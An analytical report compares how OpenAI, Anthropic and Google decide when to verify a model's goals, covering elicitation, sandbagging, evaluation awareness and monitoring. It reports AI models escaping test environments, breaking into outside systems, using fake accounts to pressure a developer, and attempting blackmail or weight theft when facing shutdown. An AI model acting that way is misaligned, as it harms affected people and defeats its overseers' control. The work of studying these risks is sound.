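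OpenAI's framework listed long-range autonomy and sandbagging only as "research categories", a label for possible sources of severe harm that OpenAI wanted to study but didn't yet consider ready for formal tracking. Neither had a High or Critical threshold, although long-range autonomy was the closest match to long-horizon planning and sandbagging is a major threat to measuring that ability.

In May 2026, OpenAI added a document written to meet California's and the European Union's rules, although OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out three tiers for loss of control, each combining sustained work with deception:

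- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex, multi-step tasks but falls short of expert humans. It deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios.
- **Tier 2:** The model has roughly the impact of an expert carrying out complex, sustained tasks. It can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the most expert humans on most complex projects and works autonomously for extended periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

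These tiers come closer than the other companies' thresholds to describing the planning ability a model would need to pursue a hidden aim. The examples for tier 3 include avoiding detection while carrying out detailed, multi-step plans. But it isn't clear which tier applies to a model that plans at an expert level but has shown no ability to evade monitors. Testers can get some evidence about evasion by instructing a model to hide flaws and seeing whether reviewers find them. It is harder to test whether a model can evade testers on its own initiative, because they would observe nothing if it succeeded. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement.

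OpenAI treats the result of a one-off test as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has also treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence that they had crossed it, because it could not rule this out. OpenAI names misalignment as a possible source of loss of control but does not tie any tier to a particular finding about a model's goals. It must judge the remaining risk acceptable and record its reasons, including the foreseeable conditions under which they might no longer hold.

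In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated the model's abilities. In this case, underestimating a model's abilities delayed a safeguard, although the safeguard was monitoring and not goal verification.

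In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, which it said no longer fitted the systems it was building. It also required the new monitoring for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. The monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing. Like Anthropic's promise about models better than Opus 4.5, this rule defines its threshold by comparison with an existing model.

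OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", as quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. By September, the company had confirmed that rating, which its *Path to Astra* explains as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. No planning threshold prompted the hold, but a cyber threshold helped bring about a demand for evidence of alignment, which gives some support to Karnofsky's use of separate tripwires for separate dangers.

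Later documents gave more weight to the stage a model has reached. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and said a framework to codify the practice was in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment.

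日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news account of that document, describes a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, where it may reach the internet, internal messages and source code, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and "monitorability". Monitorability is how easily observers can detect misbehaviour. For example, cheating is easier to detect if the model writes down its intention to cheat.

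Some of these tests look for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. Others replay records from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, to see how the model tends to behave in ordinary work. The model undergoes broader testing before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short of its standard. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) supplements fixed tests and monitoring with adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misaligned behaviour.

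This is a substantial change from the 2025 framework. A frontier model now gets alignment tests because it is intended for staff use, regardless of its score on a planning test.

### Why no planning score serves as the trigger

OpenAI sets performance levels in advance for some of its tests, and a model that reaches one may have crossed a threshold. The company then weighs other evidence, such as expert red-teaming and third-party evaluations, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. Google similarly combines test results with other information in its alert thresholds. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

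Some other developers rely more on quantitative benchmarks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, and singles out xAI and Magic for heavily emphasizing such benchmarks.

Outsiders can check a fixed score. If a policy requires goal verification once a model scores 50% on week-long tasks, a regulator can ask for the result and the scaffold. But the score depends heavily on elicitation, so the rule would also need to specify the elicitation method and be updated whenever a better one appeared. A company's judgement can take new methods into account immediately, but the company may want to release the model. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ widely on what counts as a good assessment, and says third parties should ideally decide whether a safety argument is adequate.

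Developers may adopt another kind of numerical trigger. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post, describes proposed thresholds that several developers would share. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached one. Measuring perplexity requires no scaffold, so a badly built one couldn't make the model seem less capable. But perplexity gives little direct evidence of whether a model can carry out a long plan, and the proposal doesn't specify the exact threshold.

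### Ability, use and results

The main advantage of an ability-based trigger is that it can work before anyone depends on a model, but it is also the kind that weak elicitation is most likely to delay. Weak elicitation is less likely to delay a use-based trigger, because a company can look up which systems a model has access to, and the model can't hide that access by failing a test. But someone has to notice when the company has come to rely heavily on the model, which is hard when use grows gradually. For example, one team might start using a model to review training code, and nine more might follow over the next few months. A trigger tied to use in one company also doesn't cover a stolen copy elsewhere.

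Google's acceleration level and Anthropic's doubled pace of progress depend on the results of ordinary work, which also serves to elicit the models' capabilities. Google doesn't expect outside groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does, so it treats its own progress as useful evidence of what its models can do. This addresses the problem of artificial tests well, but the evidence arrives after the model has been doing the work. That is late for verifying the model's goals, since a misaligned model could have influenced the same research.

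How a rule combines its conditions also affects when the examination starts. Anthropic's high-stakes threshold requires all three of heavy reliance, sensitive access and moderate ability. If testers underestimate the model's capacity for subterfuge, they will treat the threshold as uncrossed however much access the model has. If any one condition were enough, the examination would start earlier, but it would also cover many models that turn out to be weak or little used. OpenAI's November procedure comes close to this for frontier models, because moving a model to staff use is enough to require alignment tests.

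| Rule | Trigger | Evidence that counts | What the company must show about goals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (2025) | Ability: fully automates an entry-level researcher's work | An argument that the model is, or is not, far enough from the threshold | The main risks from misaligned goals, and how it has mitigated them |
| Anthropic, high-stakes misalignment (2026) | Use and ability: heavy reliance, sensitive access, moderate autonomy and subterfuge | Ability and alignment evaluations, monitoring | Own plan: report propensities and risk. Industry recommendation: a strong argument against catastrophic sabotage |
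| Anthropic, automated research (2026) | Ability or result: replaces all research staff, or progress doubles | Judgement of substitution and of the pace of progress | Own plan: systematic alignment assessments. Industry recommendation: no dangerous goals, or catastrophe otherwise unlikely |
| Google, Stealth and Situational Awareness (2026) | Ability: Google cannot rule out significant undermining of control | Early warning evaluations, expert judgement | Acceptable risk after safeguards, or harmful propensities very unlikely |
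| Google, AI research levels (2026) | Result or ability: progress accelerates, or a model automates any AI research team's work | Evaluations and Google's own research progress | A safety case, which may include evidence on propensities |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (2025) | Ability or result: from a strong research assistant to fully automated research | Ability tests and the pace of progress | No set finding; safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk |
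| OpenAI, loss-of-control tiers (May 2026) | Ability: sustained complex work combined with evasion | Preset test levels, red-teaming, holistic judgement | No set finding; remaining risk must be acceptable |
| OpenAI, stage reviews (November 2026) | Use: move to staff use, then to public release | Alignment and monitorability tests, replayed coding work | Evidence that meets OpenAI's own standard |

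## The case for testing harder and triggering earlier

Most of the companies' rules still depend on how well the model is tested. One response is to keep the capability threshold but treat every test score as an underestimate. Testers would work harder to draw out the model's abilities, which shrinks the elicitation gap. To allow for the rest of the gap, the developer would start goal verification at a lower score than the one it considers dangerous.

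### An elicitation procedure

METR's 2024 proposal is still the fullest public procedure. AISI has its own protocol, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of testing bodies from ten governments, published another guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. The network wrote its guide mainly for tests simpler than agent tests, but says much of it applies to agent tests too. The combined advice from all three has seven steps.

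1. Remove refusals. The tester starts with a "helpful-only" model, which follows instructions without declining harmful ones. METR also counts false claims of inability as refusals, such as a model saying that it can't use the internet when it can, and "laziness", where the model does part of a task and suggests that someone else finish it. Outside testers need the developer's help with this step. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for a helpful-only model, a way to switch safeguards off, and access for further training.
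2. Fix avoidable tool failures. The prompt may describe a tool's syntax wrongly, or a time limit may stop the run too soon. The company hosting the model may also be running a degraded copy, so the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests comparing a few early results with published scores.
3. Build the scaffold on separate development tasks. A scaffold tuned on the tasks that count towards the final score can make the model look better than it is. The network's rule of thumb is 2 to 5 tasks for exploration, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and 20–30% that the tester doesn't look at until the end.
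4. Raise the computing budget. The model gets longer to reason and more attempts. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* recommends allowing many attempts where the threat allows them, as in coding. A model writing an exploit can run ten versions and keep the one that works, but a model lying to its supervisor may only get one try.
5. Fine-tune, which means training the model further. METR asks for at least basic training in following instructions, using tools and working as an agent.
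6. Read the transcripts of failed runs. Besides the "spurious" and "real" failures described earlier, METR has a category for "tradeoffs", where an easy fix for one task may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent might check each step so carefully that it runs out of budget. The tester can correct such failures during the final test, or try to fix them on the development tasks and count any that remain as real.
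7. Report what is left. METR wants a written explanation of every final run that fell short, and a declaration that the testers know of no easy way to improve the results dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the score. AISI also has its researchers record the techniques that didn't help.

Testers have a lot of discretion under this procedure because they decide which runs to repeat or exclude. As a safeguard, METR says this discretion should never lower the total score, and it treats a significant drop after testers redo or remove runs as evidence of gaming.

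The third step is difficult for planning tests because long tasks are scarce. METR acknowledged that its early task suite had only a few tasks at the hard end. Suppose a tester has 40 week-long tasks and saves 10 for the final score. A model with a true success rate of 60% on such tasks has about a 17% chance of finishing fewer than five of the ten and missing a 50% threshold by bad luck. With all 40 tasks in the final test, the chance would be about 7%. It would probably be better to develop the scaffold on shorter tasks written for the purpose and keep the long ones for the final test, although a scaffold that works well for a day may fail over a week.

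### How hard is hard enough

Testers can always try one more scaffold, so they need a way to decide when to stop. Redwood Research proposes matching the strongest effort that anyone could make in the deployment being judged. The developer replaces each person or model it doesn't trust with a "bounding adversary", a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. In Redwood's example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. If the team can't get dangerous help from the model, the terrorists probably can't either.

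This comparison works best when the model and its surroundings stay fixed. If the developer publishes the model's weights, researchers everywhere can improve it for years, and no red team can stand in for all of them. Redwood suggests treating changing conditions as a series of fixed periods and rerunning the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. Between tests, the red team can read the same published research as a lone terrorist, so it should keep its advantage over that adversary. But retesting only protects people if the developer can still act on the result, and it can't restrict a stolen copy the way it can restrict a model on its own servers.

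If a model has hidden goals, the model itself is the adversary, so testers can't make this comparison. Redwood describes two ways to argue that a test still gives a safe upper bound.

The simpler approach is to prompt a helpful-only model. The developer has to list the reasons the model might underperform, argue that helpful-only training removes most of them, and show that the rest are unlikely. Reluctance to do harm is relatively easy to remove because it affects many tasks, some of which the developer can include in the training. A tendency to underperform only on the most important tests could survive that training.

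The other way is to train the model on the dangerous task itself, or on something close to it. For this to work, whatever holds the model back on the test must also appear in training, the training must penalise it, and the penalty must actually remove it. Redwood gives examples of how this can go wrong:

- A developer has ten dangerous tasks and uses five for training and five for testing. Colluding with other models lands in the test half. If the model underperforms only on collusion, the training may do nothing about it.
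- Demonstrations by people teach the model a worse method than its own, as in the physics example earlier. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as people did.
- A model learns to improve over a few days of work, and this skill carries over to a month of work. The developer may have no reliable way to train the model over a whole month, and so no way to bring the longer skill out.

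The last example is speculative, and Redwood is describing a particular kind of model that keeps updating an internal memory. But that example is the most worrying for a threshold based on long-horizon planning, because the test would be weakest on the longest tasks.

### Margins in the written rules

Google's main safety margin is the "alert threshold", which Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, defined in February 2025 as a level that flags when a model may reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. The threshold must therefore be below the critical level by at least as much as models could improve between two rounds.

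The first version of Google's framework, from May 2024, scheduled those rounds for every sixfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, and for every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 used a fourfold increase or three months. In October 2024, Anthropic kept the fourfold figure but lengthened the other interval to six months of accumulated improvements. Longer intervals give testers time for better elicitation but call for a wider margin.

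It makes sense to count both compute and months when deciding when to test. Compute indicates how much stronger a new model is likely to be, while testing after a set number of months can detect when an existing model has become more capable because someone built a better scaffold for it.

Version 3.1 of Google's framework sets no fixed interval between assessments. After a model's first external release, Google fully reassesses later versions if they have changed enough to undermine the case for their safety. It can test more often or move the alert if progress makes the margin too thin. This is more flexible, but it is hard to choose a large enough margin when nobody knows the date of the next assessment. The framework also defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. The Stealth and Situational Awareness level, which matters most for hidden goals, has none, although its "cannot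 rule out" wording provides some margin.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) shows the alerts in use. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. Google then looked at 13 newer challenges that simulated whole attacks. The model completed none, and Google concluded that it was still below the critical level. An early trigger should work this way, with an easy-to-run test leading to a harder one.

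The alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is less reassuring. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached it, and for a time Google could not rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Google then revised its method to focus more directly on expected real-world harm. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert, even though it beat Deep Think on one of the biology benchmarks. The new method may well be better, but if a company can change how it decides whether a model has reached an alert, someone outside the company needs to check its reasons. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the current version, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

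### What the European Union requires

METR's comparison of company policies found that seven have provisions on elicitation and nine on how often to test. The European Union's 2025 code for general-purpose AI (GPAI), the *Code of Practice for GPAI*, is more specific. It requires developers who sign it to use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation, to minimise the risk that they underestimate a model or that the model deceives its testers. The Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice, so developers can't meet this requirement just by copying the rest of the industry.

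Signatories must at least match both the elicitation that the relevant malicious users could manage and the way people are expected to use the model, including its likely scaffolds and tools. If customers already run similar models inside an elaborate coding agent, for example, the developer can't rely on a test with a bare command line unless it can rule out similar use of the new model.

Under the Code, testers should also get the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most risks and methods. The same standards apply to tests of a model's propensities, so weak elicitation would also be a failing in goal verification.

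These are minimum standards for a test, and they don't specify how far below a dangerous level a developer should act. When a developer skips full testing because a new model resembles one already judged safe, the Code does call for a "sufficiently wide safety margin" but gives no number. Developers can also choose another way to comply with the underlying law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission can enforce the law's rules on these models from 2 August 2026.

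Published test reports give some idea of how companies compare with the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) mentions that cyber tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had flexible limits on how much text the model could produce, and that some weapons tests included results from five attempts. Both are ways to raise the computing budget.

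### Can a developer's own research replace the test?

Google assumes that outsiders may try much harder than its own testers to draw out most of a model's dangerous abilities. AI research is the exception described earlier, because Google doesn't expect outsiders to try significantly harder than its own researchers, who are the bounding adversary in Redwood's terms.

There is much truth in this, because the researchers want useful work from the model, have full access to it, and can keep trying for months. But similar effort doesn't guarantee the best result. If five equally skilled groups looked independently for the best way to use a model, each would have only a one in five chance of finding the best of the five methods. Once Google releases a model, the other groups include every company that builds agents on top of it. Google may soon catch up with the methods they publish by copying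 them, but it can't copy those they keep secret. Frontier developers can also misjudge their own models. According to its chief scientist, OpenAI underestimated the model that escaped its test environment in July 2026.

The evidence Google DeepMind published for Gemini 3 Pro was also weaker than this argument suggests. Google tested the model's research ability on five RE-Bench tasks, leaving out two that needed the internet, and used METR's existing scaffold with minimal changes. The model got 16 two-hour attempts at each task. Google inferred from the low score that the model could not yet substantially accelerate AI progress, but did not report measuring that progress directly. The score was far enough below the alert threshold that a better scaffold might not have mattered, but this was an ordinary benchmark test, with the usual risk that weak elicitation understates a model's ability.

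The bigger limitation for goal verification is that research doesn't elicit a model's stealth abilities. Google's staff have good reason to find out whether a model can run a long experiment, but their daily work gives them little reason to test whether it can evade a monitor while doing so. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges, and Google's research progress can't show whether it would have solved more with better elicitation. Google's claim therefore seems reasonable for research ability, including much of the planning it involves, but a model with a hidden aim would also need to avoid getting caught.

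### Cost, false alarms and the missing upper limit

Good elicitation takes a lot of time and effort. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could follow its procedure within a month, but warned that correcting failures during the test might still require a lot of labour. A team that spent a month on each quarterly retest would be testing for a third of the year. Better scaffolds are also useful products, so safety testers who publish their methods may speed up the progress they are worried about.

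Developers can save money by testing in stages. Members of the Frontier Model Forum often begin by comparing a new model with earlier ones on cheap benchmarks, and move to costlier tests if it comes close to a level of concern. But a cheap test with little elicitation can underestimate the model, and the better tests may then never be run. The first stage therefore needs the widest margin between the score that triggers further testing and the level of concern.

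Harder testing can also overestimate a model's capabilities. METR warns that testers may dismiss real failures as spurious, and an agent may find an unintended shortcut. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 cyber challenges, two of them using unintended shortcuts that made the challenges only slightly easier. Google DeepMind counted both as solved after its experts read the transcripts and concluded that the model could probably have solved them without the shortcuts.

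A false alarm does less harm if it leads to an examination of the model's goals than if it leads to a ban. But alarms become less informative when they are frequent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached Google's cyber alert without reaching the critical level, so by the third model the alert gave Google little new information. Google had anticipated this and built harder challenges. If every new frontier model set off a goal-verification alert, the developer would in effect be verifying all of them, and the threshold would only exempt weaker models. Someone who favours early triggers could accept that outcome, since they are worried about the strongest models.

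The most basic objection is that nobody knows when elicitation has revealed everything a model can do. *Why are you sure that effective “evals” can exist even in principle?*, a comment in an online discussion, doubts that better tests of a model's outward behaviour can close the gap between what tests show and what the model can do, even in principle. METR had this problem in practice when it tested OpenAI's o1 models in 2024. Small changes to the scaffold improved the results substantially, many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR could not confidently set an upper bound on the models' capabilities in the time it had.

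Under Redwood's approach, however, the developer only needs an upper bound that holds in a particular deployment until the next test. Testers can also track how much each round of improvements raises the score. They have more reason to stop if two rounds take it from 40% to 55% to 57% than if they take it from 40% to 50% to 60%. The score may still have levelled off because the team has run out of ideas, so METR's suggestion of a second team is valuable. If a team with different methods can't raise the score much either, a smaller margin is easier to defend. If it can, the developer should widen the margin and reconsider the models it has already cleared.

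## The case for assessing goals whatever the capability tests show

If a developer examines the goals of every frontier model, a misleadingly low capability score can't delay the examination. The developer doesn't need to know first how much its tests underestimate a model, although it may still misjudge how much harm a bad goal could do.

Anthropic moved towards this position when it promised sabotage risk reports for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it expected future models to come close to its threshold for autonomous AI research.

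The promise still depends on comparing capabilities, so weak models remain exempt. But comparing two models is less sensitive to poor elicitation than measuring one against a fixed threshold. If a bad scaffold takes 20 points off both scores, the better model still scores higher. The comparison is misleading mainly when the scaffold suits the old model better than the new one.

Examining models that are probably harmless also gives developers practice. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) knew of no complete affirmative case from any other frontier developer when they wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, and Anthropic had never prepared one either. Auditors can make their early mistakes on a model too weak to exploit them and use the results as a baseline for stronger models.

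Models below a threshold can also misbehave. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, so its policy did not require an affirmative case about the model's goals.

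Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the year's cybersecurity incidents partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. This is despite the possibility that a model that believes its target is simulated is simply doing the exercise. Anthropic examined Opus 4.6's goals in February, despite the missing trigger, but didn't discover the January incident until August, so examining a model's goals early doesn't guarantee finding what matters.

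### How developers examine a model's goals

The most detailed public account of the methods is the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 by Anthropic (2025). Its main tool was a behavioural audit, which looked for hidden goals, deceptive reasoning, sabotage of safeguards and attempts to hide dangerous abilities. The audit used well over a dozen kinds of test and hundreds of hours of conversation between people and the model. In some tests, another AI system acted as the auditor and varied a scenario to try to provoke a particular behaviour.

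Anthropic found no significant signs of coherent hidden goals in Opus 4, but the model sometimes tried to blackmail people or steal its own weights in extreme simulations that indicated it was about to be shut down. This behaviour was rare and hard to elicit, and the model nearly always described openly what it was doing. Anthropic concluded that the goals behind it came largely from the scenarios and did not reflect a consistent aim across conversations.

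Audits become less informative when models recognise that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Opus 4 showed clear written signs of it in about 5% of its conversations with the automated auditor, and Anthropic saw little change in its behaviour in those cases. But this figure leaves out any cases where the model recognised the test without writing it down. Anthropic saw warning signs in the next models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while outside reviewers were still working on the pilot.

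Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which AISI deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better in follow-up tests, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models recognising the test. If two expert teams can't tell which explanation is right, a good result is weak evidence of how the newer models would behave in real use.

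Developers can check their methods on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. If an audit misses a planted problem, it would probably miss a similar one that arose by accident. Anthropic had run two such exercises by the time of the pilot, and it caught the planted behaviour in both. This is encouraging but limited evidence, since a method that catches only half of such models would succeed in both trials a quarter of the time. Anthropic also acknowledges that strong model organisms are difficult to build, so the planted problems may have been easier to find than real ones.

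Interpretability could help because it doesn't rely on the model choosing to misbehave in front of a tester. Anthropic made no significant use of it in the pilot, but expected it to give firmer assurance against models that intentionally undermine their evaluations. The tools are still well short of establishing what a model's goals are. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 report, quotes Anthropic's definition of misalignment. That definition depends on what a reasonable person would think of a computation inside the model if they fully understood it, for example through interpretability tools that "may not currently exist".

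Developers also gather evidence from use. For Opus 4, Anthropic monitored most internal use of its coding assistant, reviewed code before merging it, and collected complaints from staff and customers. Unexpected findings after release are a useful check on the original audit. The most concerning new finding was that, in long conversations, Opus 4 encouraged simulated users who had serious delusions. The original audit had examined this problem only lightly, with mostly reassuring results.

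Records of use can help only if someone searches the right ones. Anthropic found three of the four cybersecurity incidents by scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in a set it had overlooked, in which the models also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. The wider search found no further incidents of similar or worse severity.

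By April 2026, the evidence also covered training. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, has sections on monitoring the training data and on whether training had contaminated the tests. Contamination is a serious concern for all of these methods. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that a company may report good results on alignment benchmarks when training has only taught the model to do well on them. She says the science of loss-of-control risk is at an early stage, with no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control.

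### The pilot report's three claims

The pilot was practice for the affirmative case that Anthropic's policy would have required above AI R&D-4. Opus 4 had not reached that level. Anthropic rated the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe as very low but not completely negligible, and based this on three claims:

1. **Weak reliability.** Opus 4 often made clear errors on complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
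2. **Weak deception.** It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
3. **No consistent dangerous goals.** It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed stable across conversations, although it might still act badly in rare situations.

The third claim is about goals, but it depends on the second. To fake good behaviour throughout the audit, Opus 4 would have had to recognise the tests reliably and never give itself away across hundreds of simulated settings. Anthropic thought this unlikely because the model was bad at hiding things. It thought so partly because the model was unreliable at complex work in general, so attempts at sabotage would fail often enough for people to notice.

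Anthropic tested the second claim directly by having Opus 4 attempt covert tasks while another system monitored it. The model did poorly, but Anthropic wasn't highly confident in its elicitation and thought more work on the prompts might noticeably improve the results. It had made only a moderate effort on one test, including some small-scale fine-tuning that didn't work, and had run another with the standard prompts and no extra elicitation.

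Reading Opus 4's reasoning was also a problem, because training had put some pressure on the model that probably discouraged it from revealing harmful information there. Internal miscommunication about this practice came to light only when METR asked questions. Anthropic moved away from the practice for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5.

The conclusion still seems reasonable for Opus 4. The model was generally unreliable in ordinary work, where Anthropic had a strong incentive to get its best performance. This was strongly reassuring about plans that required long, careful execution, but Anthropic said it was less reassuring about harm from a single action. METR and an internal review team both endorsed the risk rating but raised doubts about parts of the argument. METR (2025) says its reviewers saw unredacted drafts and obtained additional nonpublic evidence.

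Anthropic warned that models in the relatively near future might be able to subvert many of the methods it had used. The first claim became outdated first, because by mid-2026 agents were completing the weeks-long coding tasks in MirrorCode.

### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 the same rating of "very low but not negligible". Its threat model included occasional pursuit of dangerous goals and innocent mistakes in high-stakes settings, as well as persistent scheming. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the report also noted that Opus 4.6 seemed more willing than earlier models to manipulate or deceive other participants when told to single-mindedly pursue a narrow objective. This behavior resembles one of the two problems that Anthropic later blamed for the cybersecurity incidents, so the audit had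 found the disposition even though nobody had found the January break-in.

METR reviewed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report because Anthropic revised it after publication. In *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the later version, METR's reviewers thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but could improve it in places with additional analysis.

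Anthropic's August 2026 report covers its models as of 15 July, including "Model 2", an unreleased system somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff use it heavily to write software and generate training data. This internal use makes Model 2 one of the most important models to examine, but a rule tied to public release would not have covered it.

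Anthropic's argument now has eight main claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. As Mowshowitz summarises the evidence, the models are bad at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning, at disguising their actions, and at choosing when to misbehave. None of the eight claims is that the models are unreliable at long tasks.

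Anthropic then divides the risk into three kinds of misalignment. Some is already known. Some could be unknown and pervasive, so that it affects behaviour across a broad range of situations. The rest could be unknown and context-dependent, appearing only under conditions narrow enough for testing to miss. For each kind,

risk = P(this misalignment exists) × expected harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent,

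and the total is the sum of the three.

Weak covert ability helps keep all three factors small. An audit is more likely to have found the misalignment, a harmful plan is more likely to fail, and monitors are more likely to catch it. But one mistake about covert ability can make all three factors larger than estimated. If each were three times as large as Anthropic thought, the risk would be 27 times as large. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if its first claim were false.

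The claim that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" has the same weakness. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence, and considers none of them strong enough alone. The alignment assessment and experience with earlier models each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experience with deliberately adversarial training and a review of how the company trained these particular models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify more confidence than any one of them, provided they would fail for different reasons. But a model that could hide its goals might have passed the alignment assessment by hiding them, and similar models might have passed earlier assessments in the same way.

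Anthropic raised its overall rating from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz reads the report as saying that its claims would support "very low", but that Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. These accounts are compatible, since the incidents were a good reason for Anthropic to be less certain. The change is therefore only weak evidence that the models' goals got worse between February and August.

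Mowshowitz agrees that the models probably lack strong covert abilities for now, but doubts some of the evidence. Most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise and do badly on deliberately. He also doubts that monitoring would catch a serious attempt, because Anthropic noticed its models' unintended internet access only when it reviewed old transcripts after OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. The August report discloses further problems, including considerable grading pressure on models' written reasoning during training and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic lists stronger covert abilities and more widespread evaluation awareness among the ways its assessment could be wrong.

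### Why the examination still depends on ability

METR's October 2026 review of the August report was relatively lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but made no redactions.

Their agreement that the risk was low rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

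A developer can examine a model's goals without waiting for it to reach a capability threshold, and still use capability tests to interpret the results. Suppose that 10% of models at some level have a dangerous goal. An audit clears every harmless model and catches 90% of the dangerous models that can't hide their goals, but only 20% of those that can. If no dangerous model can hide its goals, a clean audit lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If all of them can, the chance falls only to about 8%. A developer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a dangerous model could hide its goals should estimate, after a clean audit, about a 3% chance that the model is dangerous.

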